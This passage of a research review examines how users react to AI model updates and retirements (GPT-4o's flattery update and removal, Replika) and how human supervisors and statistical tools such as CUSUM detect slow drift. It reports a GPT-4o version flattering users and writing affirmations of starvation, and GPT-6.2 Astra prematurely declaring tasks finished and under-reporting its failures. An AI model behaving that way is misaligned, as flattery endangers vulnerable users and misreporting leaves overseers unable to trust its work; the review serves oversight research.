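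OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that much of the regression was a change in the model's default behaviour. But the instructions are part of Codex, so a company that uses the model in its own software may have to write and test similar ones.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the new models declared finished too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements, which would mean they tested a slightly different version from the public release. But ten days after the release, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still described user feedback as mostly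 negative. Mowshowitz wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. These impressions come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how often the problems occur. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did acknowledge that the company had more work to do on making the models pleasant to work with.

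## How users respond when a provider changes or withdraws a model

Users react to a model's manner, how the provider introduces a change and whether they can refuse it, as well as to what test scores measure. OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, and the companion app Replika in 2023, changed their chatbots in ways that angered many users. It is hard to tell which aspect of the changes angered them, because most of the changes were sudden, came with little warning, left users no choice and altered a manner that some of them valued.

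### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

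The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In one, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training, where the model learns to produce more of the responses that score highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users received the combined effect of these small changes all at once, as a large change in the model's behaviour.

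Most of OpenAI's test results before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update, and its release notes gave too little information.

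Users complained, and after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block future releases over personality problems and to announce even subtle updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

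The favourable A/B test and the later complaints do not necessarily conflict. Compliments may please someone comparing two answers but become irritating after a few days. The people who complained may also have had different tastes from the test participants.

The rollback was as abrupt as the update, and users had no choice about either, but OpenAI reported no protest against the rollback. This suggests that users objected mainly to the update's flattery and less to its suddenness. However, the rollback came with an explanation, and it returned users to a version they already knew, so they had little to relearn.

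### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users had little warning and could not decline the switch. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, while Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, says it did so within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

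Subscribers regained access to GPT-4o, but from September ChatGPT could send their sensitive and emotional messages to another model even when they had selected GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among the subscribers who could choose it. It could also represent about half a million people, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025.

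Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On 11 March, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models whose improved personality it had cited as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 soon had to adjust again.

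### What the protesters said

Three studies analysed posts by people who protested against these decisions. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. More than half fitted none of Lai's categories.

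Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to demand rights or a say in decisions (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that losing the choice turned individual grievances into a collective protest. The evidence for this is thin, because much of the association comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which also used the language of rights. Among 41 posts that described the loss of choice less forcefully, 15% used such language, no higher than among posts that barely mentioned the loss or did not mention it. Writing that a company forced a change is also close to making a claim about rights, so the two measures may overlap.

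Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours. Attachment to the model appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, and only six of the 150 were mainly about performance. Naito attributes the language difference to culture, but the study was small and did not control for other differences between the two groups.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini classified the posts and could assign each up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o or opposing related changes. It found at least one such reason in 22,879 posts.

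| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o. Users asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, in only 12% of these posts, and for compensation in 1%.

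These studies cover people who chose to protest, often repeatedly (accounts in Wu's study posted ten times on average), so the percentages don't show how common each grievance was among ChatGPT users. Wu's figures are also provisional because the reliability checks so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts.

### Replika in 2023

In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbot but kept the chatbot available. According to Lai's summary of a case study by Ciriello and colleagues, users experienced the abrupt removal as the death of their companion and felt betrayed. In March 2023, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

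Naito compares this reaction with how users responded to two changes in less companion-like systems, the safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Those users complained mainly about creative restrictions, accuracy or cost, while users of Replika and GPT-4o expressed grief. The comparison suggests that attachment affects how users react to a change, but Naito chose the four cases as illustrations and did not measure attachment in the other three.

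### Which causes the cases can separate

All these changes were abrupt for the individual user, so they can't show whether a gradual change would have caused less anger. Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, subscribers could use both the old model and its successors for about six months. This gave them time to adjust, although they still lost access in one step.

Users had little warning when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and about two weeks' warning in February 2026, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. This does not show that notice is useless, because the two removals differed in other ways. By February most users had moved to newer models, and those who remained were probably the most attached. The retirement also looked final, and the announcement gave an established movement time to mobilise. Posting rose rapidly as soon as OpenAI announced the date.

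Restoring GPT-4o gave subscribers back both their choice of model and the manner they were attached to, so it is hard to tell how much each loss contributed to the protests. OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models, but the protests continued. Some users evidently did not consider the adjustable models equivalent to GPT-4o, whether because of differences in manner or ability or because of their history with the old model.

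Complaints about worse performance may have been accurate, since an update can make a model fail at tasks it used to handle even when overall accuracy rises. But users who miss the old model may also judge its successor harshly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, notes that protesters called the newer models "cold" and "robotic" before any published study had measured the difference. A general loss of ability is a less likely explanation for complaints about Replika, because the company had removed a particular kind of conversation. Its users still lost a choice and part of a relationship at the same time.

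In April 2025, users complained that a version of GPT-4o was too agreeable. In August, others mourned the loss of GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style. The April complaints were about an extreme version, but people clearly differ in how much warmth they want. A change to a model's default manner will therefore disappoint some users, however gradual it is.

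### Update opacity

Users may know that a model has changed but be unable to understand how or why its behaviour differs. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. By Hatherley's definition, it occurs when even experts who inspect a model cannot say why its output for a given input differs from an earlier version's.

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic system. After an update, she enters the same symptoms for a similar patient and gets a different diagnosis. She can't assume that the later diagnosis is right, because updates can introduce new errors. Software that explains the current output might show which symptoms led to the new diagnosis, but it would not show why the same symptoms used to lead to the old one.

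Hatherley argues that update opacity slows relearning, because users have to work out the new version's strengths and weaknesses without knowing what changed. This affects people who knew the old version well the most. Some may simply trust the newest version, because they assume it is better or because comparing the two is exhausting.

Human experts also change their minds without explaining why, and medical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. Hatherley still defends demanding more of software, because people can ask a human expert for reasons, even a minor update can alter a model's answers dramatically, and one model can affect millions of decisions. The first reason is weaker for chatbots, which can also answer such questions, though their explanations may be guesses because they usually have no record of how an update changed them.

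The available remedies are partial. Software could explain why two versions' outputs differ, but such explanations only approximate the models' reasoning and may make users overconfident. Developers could publish "update cards" that list changes in accuracy, training data and known limitations, but these would describe the model in general and might not help a doctor treating a particular patient. Making each version more compatible with the last would leave fewer differences to explain.

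*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops this argument and sets a less demanding standard for understanding. A user needs to understand why an output changed well enough to communicate the reason and act appropriately, but she doesn't need the full causal history of the update. She may lack this understanding because nobody recorded the information, she cannot get it in time, or it is too technical for her to use.

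Reporting every change would overwhelm users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers disclose only the changes that matter for how people rely on a system in a particular setting. The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller, permitted changes can still affect how far people should rely on it.

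This proposal requires someone to judge beforehand whether a change is large enough to matter, which can be difficult. OpenAI had expected the flattery update to be subtle, and a threshold based on its tests before release would probably not have led it to warn users.

### Experiments on how people judge updates

Experiments can separate some of the changes that occur together in real updates. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed a model's explanations while keeping its predictions the same. Online workers judged 30 cases, either whether a mushroom was poisonous or whether a borrower would default on a loan. For each case, they made their own judgement, saw the model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then made a final decision.

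After 15 cases, the researchers told everyone that they were updating the model. Depending on the group, the new version highlighted the same features the old one would have, about half of them, or almost none. In one of the two loan experiments, the old model highlighted features most people consider irrelevant, such as the state where the applicant lives, and the changed explanations highlighted relevant ones, such as credit score. The other experiment reversed this order.

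The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with those whose explanations stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Participants | How the changed explanations seemed | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on self-rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | Neither more nor less sensible | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
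| Loans | 394 | More sensible | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) |
| Loans | 412 | Less sensible | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |

Changes of about the same size could therefore raise satisfaction, lower it or have no clear effect, depending on whether the new explanations made more sense to people. The evidence on trust is weaker, because both intervals included zero. The effects were larger among the 112 and 120 people in the loan experiments who had correctly learned the old model's patterns. Their trust rose or fell by about half a standard deviation, and these intervals excluded zero.

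In all three experiments, the change in explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's advice. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

Among people who had learned the old patterns, those who noticed a larger change in the explanations tended to think accuracy had improved more, even though every group received the same predictions. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to be an improvement. Because the researchers told everyone about the update, the experiments do not show how people would have reacted to an unannounced change.

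Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could tell if an update had improved a software agent. In their experiment, 280 people trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a game played on a grid. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The software then chose a possible replacement, the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections.

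One group of 69 people received only a notice of each update, which took effect automatically. In this group, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, and the rest did not. The other three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups (62 people) watched them play the board they had just corrected, another (76) a random board, and the third (73) the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

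When an update made the agent worse over the 18 boards, people who saw the most different board correctly kept the old agent 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. But they were better at recognising improvements on the familiar board itself, noticing 89.8% of them, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most different board. A familiar example can therefore help a user confirm that an update fixed her complaint, but lead her to miss new faults elsewhere.

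People's ratings did not reflect this weakness. Average satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the familiar board (4.98) and the most different one (4.90). Those who saw the familiar board even felt more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

By the end, people who saw the most different boards had agents with an average score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random boards and 8.11 for those who received only notices. The comparison with the last group overstates the value of the demonstrations, because people who received only notices could not reject a bad update. After a failure, a notice alone may still help to repair trust, according to work by Pareek and colleagues that Solomon and colleagues cite.

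A chatbot provider would find it harder to choose such revealing examples. Solomon and colleagues had a rule for scoring the game, so they could calculate where the two agents differed most. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the company had no comparable way to find conversations that would have shown users how the new GPT-4o differed from the old one.

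## How well human supervisors notice slow changes

When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, users complained within days. If the flattery had increased gradually over months, users might not have complained all at once, and overseers would have had to find the change themselves. Most experiments on how well people notice gradual changes come from outside AI and involve pilots, inspectors and people playing the part of auditors.

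### Slow faults in the cockpit

Pilots using an autopilot supervise a machine that is almost always right. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, measured how pilots of small aircraft respond when the autopilot malfunctions. In a US Federal Aviation Administration simulator, 29 pilots flew a routine trip, believing the study was about everyday autopilot use. The researchers introduced a new fault about every 15 minutes. Some pilots disconnected the autopilot at once, while others first worked against it by hand.

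| Fault | Speed | Average time to disconnect, pilots who did so at once | Average time, pilots who first overrode it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast roll | 6 degrees per second | 5.9 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Slow roll | 1 degree per second | 11.7 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Slow change of pitch | 0.2 degrees per second | 17.7 seconds | 46.2 seconds |

Pilots took longer to respond to the slower faults, but those faults had still had less effect by then. At the speeds in the table, the fast roll would tilt the aircraft by about 35 degrees in 5.9 seconds, and the slow roll by about 12 degrees in 11.7 seconds. A slow fault does more damage than a fast one only if the extra time taken to notice it more than makes up for its slower progress.

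The speed of a fault may also have affected how pilots responded to it. Eighteen of the 29 disconnected the autopilot immediately during the fast roll, but only 12 did during the slow pitch change. Three others never worked out what was wrong and flew by hand with the autopilot still connected. Seven pilots said their strategy depended on the fault, for example flying through mild failures and disconnecting for severe ones. Beringer and Harris suggest that pilots may also let a fault continue so that they can describe it to a technician. An overseer who sees a small decline in an AI system may have similar reasons to wait.

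In a second study, 24 pilots faced more extreme faults. In one, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly to one side, and the autopilot followed it, tilting the aircraft the other way. In another, called runaway trim, a motor kept pushing the nose down. The autopilot counteracted the motor at first, which hid the problem, but eventually it could no longer do so.

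| Fault | Average time to first response | Average greatest deviation among pilots who recovered | Flights lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast roll | 3.2 seconds | 38 degrees of bank | 0 of 24 |
| Drifting attitude indicator | 48.8 seconds (to a first diagnosis) | 48 degrees of bank | 0 of 24 |
| Slow change of pitch | 16.6 seconds | 2 degrees nose down | 0 of 24 |
| Runaway trim | 12.2 seconds | 9 to 12 degrees nose down | 13 of 24 |

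Pilots responded to runaway trim sooner than to the slow change of pitch, yet more than half of them had the aircraft fly too fast or come close to hitting the ground, which counted as a loss. Pilots who noticed the fault could fix it only by pulling a particular circuit breaker, and pilots took 36 seconds on average to do that. Half of the pilots also got a warning tone, which some could not hear. The tone made no apparent difference, with seven losses among pilots who had it and six among those who did not.

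By contrast, the drifting indicator led to a greater tilt than the very fast roll did, although every pilot recovered. The fault went uncorrected for long enough to outweigh its slower progress, probably because it was in the instrument that pilots would normally use to check for a tilt. However, the figure of 48.8 seconds exaggerates the delay, because pilots had the wings level again after 22 seconds on average, before they knew which instrument had failed. A faint horizon between the clouds helped them do this.

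The simulator did not move, so pilots could not feel a sudden roll as they would in the air, which may have slowed their responses to the fast faults. But they met four faults in little more than an hour, and a pilot who has flown for years without one would probably be less alert. Flight-test staff told Beringer and Harris that some test malfunctions went on until someone pointed them out to the pilot.

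*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology on faults that an autopilot hides. In a moving simulator, 20 professional pilots flew a small twin-engined aircraft as ice built up on it. The ice weakened the control that keeps the nose down, and the autopilot compensated by moving the control column further and further forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further, and the aircraft began to stall, or lose lift.

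With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed nothing until the stall. When the same pilots flew by hand, only two noticed that late, and they seem to have corrected for the ice without realising it. On average, pilots noticed after 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 seconds by hand, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Touching the controls may have helped pilots notice sooner. Of the 13 who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew, two did not notice until the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off it. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column.

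Flying by hand didn't help pilots notice another slow fault, in which one engine lost its power over a minute. They took about 20 seconds either way. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots saw the fault on the engine's pressure gauge, whereas no gauge showed the ice. This suggests supervisors can catch a gradual fault quite early if a display shows the quantity that is changing and they have time to look at it.

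### Small losses of reliability

A decline in reliability is harder to recognise than a tilting aircraft, because an aid that is right 90% of the time makes errors anyway. Tan and colleagues analysed an experiment that tested how large a decline has to be before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. For the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and nobody told them which. They checked each of the aid's results and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

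Tan and colleagues used these reports to estimate a detection threshold, the loss of reliability at which a person has a 50% chance of having reported a failure.

| Trials so far | Threshold, aid 75% reliable at first | Threshold, aid 90% reliable at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
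| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

People reported smaller losses the longer they watched. After 100 trials, the threshold was clearly higher for the aid that had been more reliable at first. The differences up to 60 trials could be due to chance.

The thresholds for 20 trials are extrapolations, since nobody in the experiment saw a loss of more than 10 points. They mainly reflect how rarely people reported anything so early. According to the fitted model, even a 10-point loss had only about a 14% chance of producing a report within 20 trials.

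The thresholds for 100 trials have a different problem, because people also reported failures when nothing had changed. The model's estimates for a typical participant after 100 trials are as follows.

| Actual loss | Chance of a report, aid 75% reliable at first | Chance of a report, aid 90% reliable at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

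With the 75% aid, people reported a loss 31% of the time even when there was none, so a small loss was enough to raise that rate to 50%. Part of the gap between the thresholds of 2.5 and 4.6 points therefore arises because people were more willing to report a loss with this aid. They were better at telling a real loss from no loss with the 90% aid, where a 5-point loss raised the chance of a report from 9% to 55%.

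Simple arithmetic may explain both results. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. But an aid that is right 75% of the time also produces alarming runs of errors more often by chance. If errors are independent, the chance that any two consecutive trials are both errors is about 6%, compared with 1% for the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues add that people who start with a very reliable aid may dismiss early errors as random.

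False reports matter more when real declines are rare. In the experiment, two-thirds of the scenarios included a loss. Suppose instead that an overseer reviews ten systems, and one of them has lost 5 points of reliability. At the rates in the table, only about 20% of the overseer's reports of a decline would be correct if the systems were initially 75% reliable, and about 42% if they were initially 90% reliable. After enough false alarms, a provider may stop investigating.

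People also differed greatly in how readily they reported, so the result of a review can depend heavily on who carries it out. With the 75% aid and no loss, the model's estimated chance of a false report is 31% for a typical person, about 75% for someone one standard deviation more ready to report, and about 6% for someone one standard deviation less ready.

These figures apply to a single small drop in reliability that lasted for the rest of the scenario, not a gradual decline. If reliability had slid by 5 points over the 100 trials, people would have seen fewer extra errors early on and would probably have taken longer to report the decline, though the experiment doesn't show how much longer. Participants also knew to look for a decline, which most users of an assistant don't.

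Even large, sudden changes in reliability are hard to judge from a few results. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students in virtual-reality headsets watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins. Once a student felt sure how reliable the robot was, its reliability either stayed the same or suddenly changed by 25 or 50 percentage points. The student then said whether it had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

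The students were right 67% of the time after a 50-point change, 48% after a 25-point change and 36% when nothing had changed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They therefore reported a change in nearly two-thirds of the trials without one. They typically decided after seeing the robot sort only five to seven objects, and those who watched for longer were more often right.

Furuya and colleagues compare the students with the simple rule of reporting an improvement whenever a robot succeeds in at least four of six attempts. If the robot's success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the rule would catch the improvement 83% of the time, while the students caught it 50% of the time. However, a robot that stays at 50% would still meet the threshold about 34% of the time, so the rule would produce many false reports. With so few observations, a supervisor has to accept either many missed changes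 or many false alarms.

### Gradual and abrupt misconduct

Beringer and Harris varied the speed of a fault, and the scratch-inspection experiment varied the size of a single step. Neither study shows whether supervisors are more likely to accept a given change if it arrives in many small steps than if it arrives all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this directly in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, but their results are now weak evidence.

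Participants saw pictures of a jar of pennies, each with someone's estimate of the jar's value. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. After that, both groups saw the same inflated estimates, and the researchers compared how often each group approved them.

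| How participants were paid | Participants | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approving estimates | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| For approving estimates (first two inflated rounds only) | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| For approving estimates | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| A fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| For judging each estimate correctly | 65 | 19% | 3% |

People may have approved some estimates that they knew were inflated. Those paid for approving earned 4% of the estimate, or about 56 cents on a $14 estimate, and faced a one-in-ten chance of an audit with a $5 penalty, an expected cost of 50 cents. They could therefore knowingly approve an inflated estimate and roughly break even. The last experiment removed this incentive by paying people $1 for each correct judgement. Far fewer approved the inflated estimates, though the gap remained.

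In the 74-person experiment, people also estimated the jar's value themselves after twelve rounds of approving or rejecting estimates. Those who had seen the gradual rise gave an average of $11.14, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. Gino and Bazerman took this as evidence that the gradual rise had partly shifted people's own sense of what the jar held, although their average was still well below $14.

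The design does not isolate the effect of small steps, because the gradual group had already seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high before the comparison began, and the sudden-jump group had seen none. Repeated exposure alone may make people more accepting of inflated estimates. In the 76-person experiment, approval in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% in the first inflated round to 37% in the sixth, though the estimates were no longer rising.

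The larger problem is that a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers describe the origin of the data in papers they wrote with Gino. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

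In 2023, Harvard Business School found that Gino had committed research misconduct (recounted in the podcast episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*). Gino sued Harvard and argues in Francesca v. Harvard's *Out of Scope* that most of the work in question fell outside the school's time limit. Bazerman said in his statement that he lost faith in the 2009 paper because of the failed replication, and he did not allege misconduct in it.

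The failed replication removes the main experimental support for the claim that people notice gradual misconduct less easily than sudden misconduct, though it does not show that they notice both equally easily. Research on people's own misconduct cannot replace that support, partly because its results conflict. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that small transgressions lead people to larger ones by weakening their moral restraint. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first committed minor ones. Deciding whether to take a bribe is also a different task from watching someone else's conduct.

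### From these tasks to AI systems

People who oversee AI systems also have to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary errors, and other parts of the system can hide the change. The autopilot in the Delft experiment kept the aircraft level until it could correct no further. A programming agent that retries failed steps may likewise deliver acceptable results for some time while its individual steps get worse. Users can also hide a decline. Someone who edits an assistant's drafts a little more each month may not see the extra work as a sign of a fault, much as the two pilots corrected for the ice without realising it.

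The drifting attitude indicator resembles an AI system that reports on its own work. If an update makes an agent less open about its failures, as happened in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an overseer who counts reported failures could see fewer of them even if the actual number rose. The pilots could check the instrument against the horizon, and an overseer needs a similar independent check, such as inspecting a sample of the finished work.

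Pilots know what level flight looks like, but overseers have no agreed standard for how warm or cautious an assistant should be. An overseer who compares its replies with last month's may accept a little more change each time. Icing can also end in a stall, which is hard to miss, whereas an assistant could keep becoming more flattering without any comparable event.

An overseer may also receive evidence more slowly than participants in the scratch-inspection task, who saw 100 results in one sitting. Suppose an overseer checks 20 answers a week from an assistant whose reliability falls from 90% by one point each week. After five weeks the overseer has also seen 100 answers, but the average loss across them is only 3 points. An overseer who behaved like a typical participant would have about a 31% chance of reporting a change by then. This estimate is rough because it treats a continuous decline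 as a constant loss of the same average size. Spreading the checks over weeks would also make the early answers harder to remember.

But overseers can save an assistant's old answers and compare them with new answers to the same requests. If the provider has kept the old version, they can also run it again. Several people can judge the pairs without knowing which version wrote which answer. Participants in these experiments had no such records and had to rely on memory or react within seconds, so a well-equipped team could probably detect more than the measured thresholds suggest.

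## How statistical monitoring catches or misses slow drift

A provider can automatically score thousands of an assistant's answers and keep the results for years, so its checks don't have to rely on anyone's memory. But success rates vary by chance, which can hide a slow decline for a long time.

### How many cases a small change takes

Suppose a team tests the old and new versions of an assistant on separate random samples of requests. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases it needs for each version is about

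7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and power.

| Change in success rate | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89.5% | 58,000 |

The number of cases needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of the change's size. If a ten-point decline comes in 20 steps of half a point, detecting the first step takes almost 300 times as many cases as detecting the whole decline.

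Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed to detect a decline. If 3% of cases go from right to wrong (negative flips) and 1% go from wrong to right, about 780 cases are enough to detect the two-point decline. But if 10% go from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, the team needs about 3,500, so the reduction mostly disappears when an update causes many negative flips.

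### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline is a record of past behaviour that stays the same. A rolling baseline is regularly updated to reflect recent behaviour, such as last week's. Suppose an assistant starts with a success rate of 90% and loses half a point a week for 40 weeks, and an alarm sounds if the rate is more than 2 points below the baseline. With a baseline fixed at 90%, the alarm sounds in the fifth week, but with the previous week's rate as the baseline, it never sounds, even though the rate falls by 20 points in total.

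| Week | Success rate | Drop since last week | Drop since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 88% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 80% | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 70% | 0.5 points | 20 points |

Ignoring sampling noise, the alarm that compares each week with the previous one never sounds, while the one with the fixed baseline sounds in week 5. Looking further back does not necessarily help. Compared with four weeks earlier, the drop is always exactly 2 points, which does not exceed the limit.

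With 500 test cases a week, noise would set off the rolling alarm in about 15% of weeks even if nothing had changed. Early in the decline, the alarm would sound in about 21% of weeks. An alarm would therefore be only weak evidence of a decline.

Rolling baselines are still useful for dating a sudden change. A practical problem with fixed baselines is that they become rolling ones if a team replaces them after each approved update.

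### Adding up small shortfalls

One low score is weak evidence of a small decline, but several in a row are stronger evidence. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *T* − *x* − *k*)

Here *T* is the target, *x* is the latest score and *k* is an allowance, a shortfall small enough to ignore. Engineers often set *k* to half the decline they want to catch. An alarm sounds when the sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The sum never goes below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot offset a later decline.

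In the invented example below, the assistant again loses half a point a week, and the team tests 500 cases each week. The target is 90%, *k* is 1 point and *h* is 4 points.

| Week | True success rate | Measured score | Shortfall minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 90.4% | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.0% | 88.6% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 88.5% | 89.2% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 87.6% | +1.4 | 1.6 |
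| 5 | 87.5% | 88.2% | +0.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 87.0% | 87.0% | +2.0 | 4.4 |

The alarm sounds in week 6, although the score never fell by more than 2 points from one week to the next. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones. The approximate averages below are for a sudden, lasting drop of 2 points, assuming normally distributed weekly scores with a standard deviation of 1.34 points.

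| Limit *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 43 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 4 points | 430 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 6 points | 4,000 weeks | 6.7 weeks |

Two more weeks of delay therefore make false alarms about ten times rarer, which matters when a provider tracks many qualities at once. A provider running 100 separate tests with a limit of 4 points should expect a false alarm about once a month.

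A simpler alarm that sounds whenever a weekly score is more than 2 points below the target would have sounded in week 4 of the example, but it would also sound by chance about once every 15 weeks. To make its false alarms as rare as those of CUSUM with a limit of 4, the team would have to raise the simpler alarm's limit to 3.8 points. It would then take about 11 weeks on average to detect the two-point drop, compared with about five for CUSUM.

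CUSUM also depends on a fixed target. If the team reset the target each week to the previous week's true success rate, the average shortfall would be only half a point. This is less than the allowance, so the sum would tend to return to zero throughout the 40 weeks.

### What a fixed baseline misses

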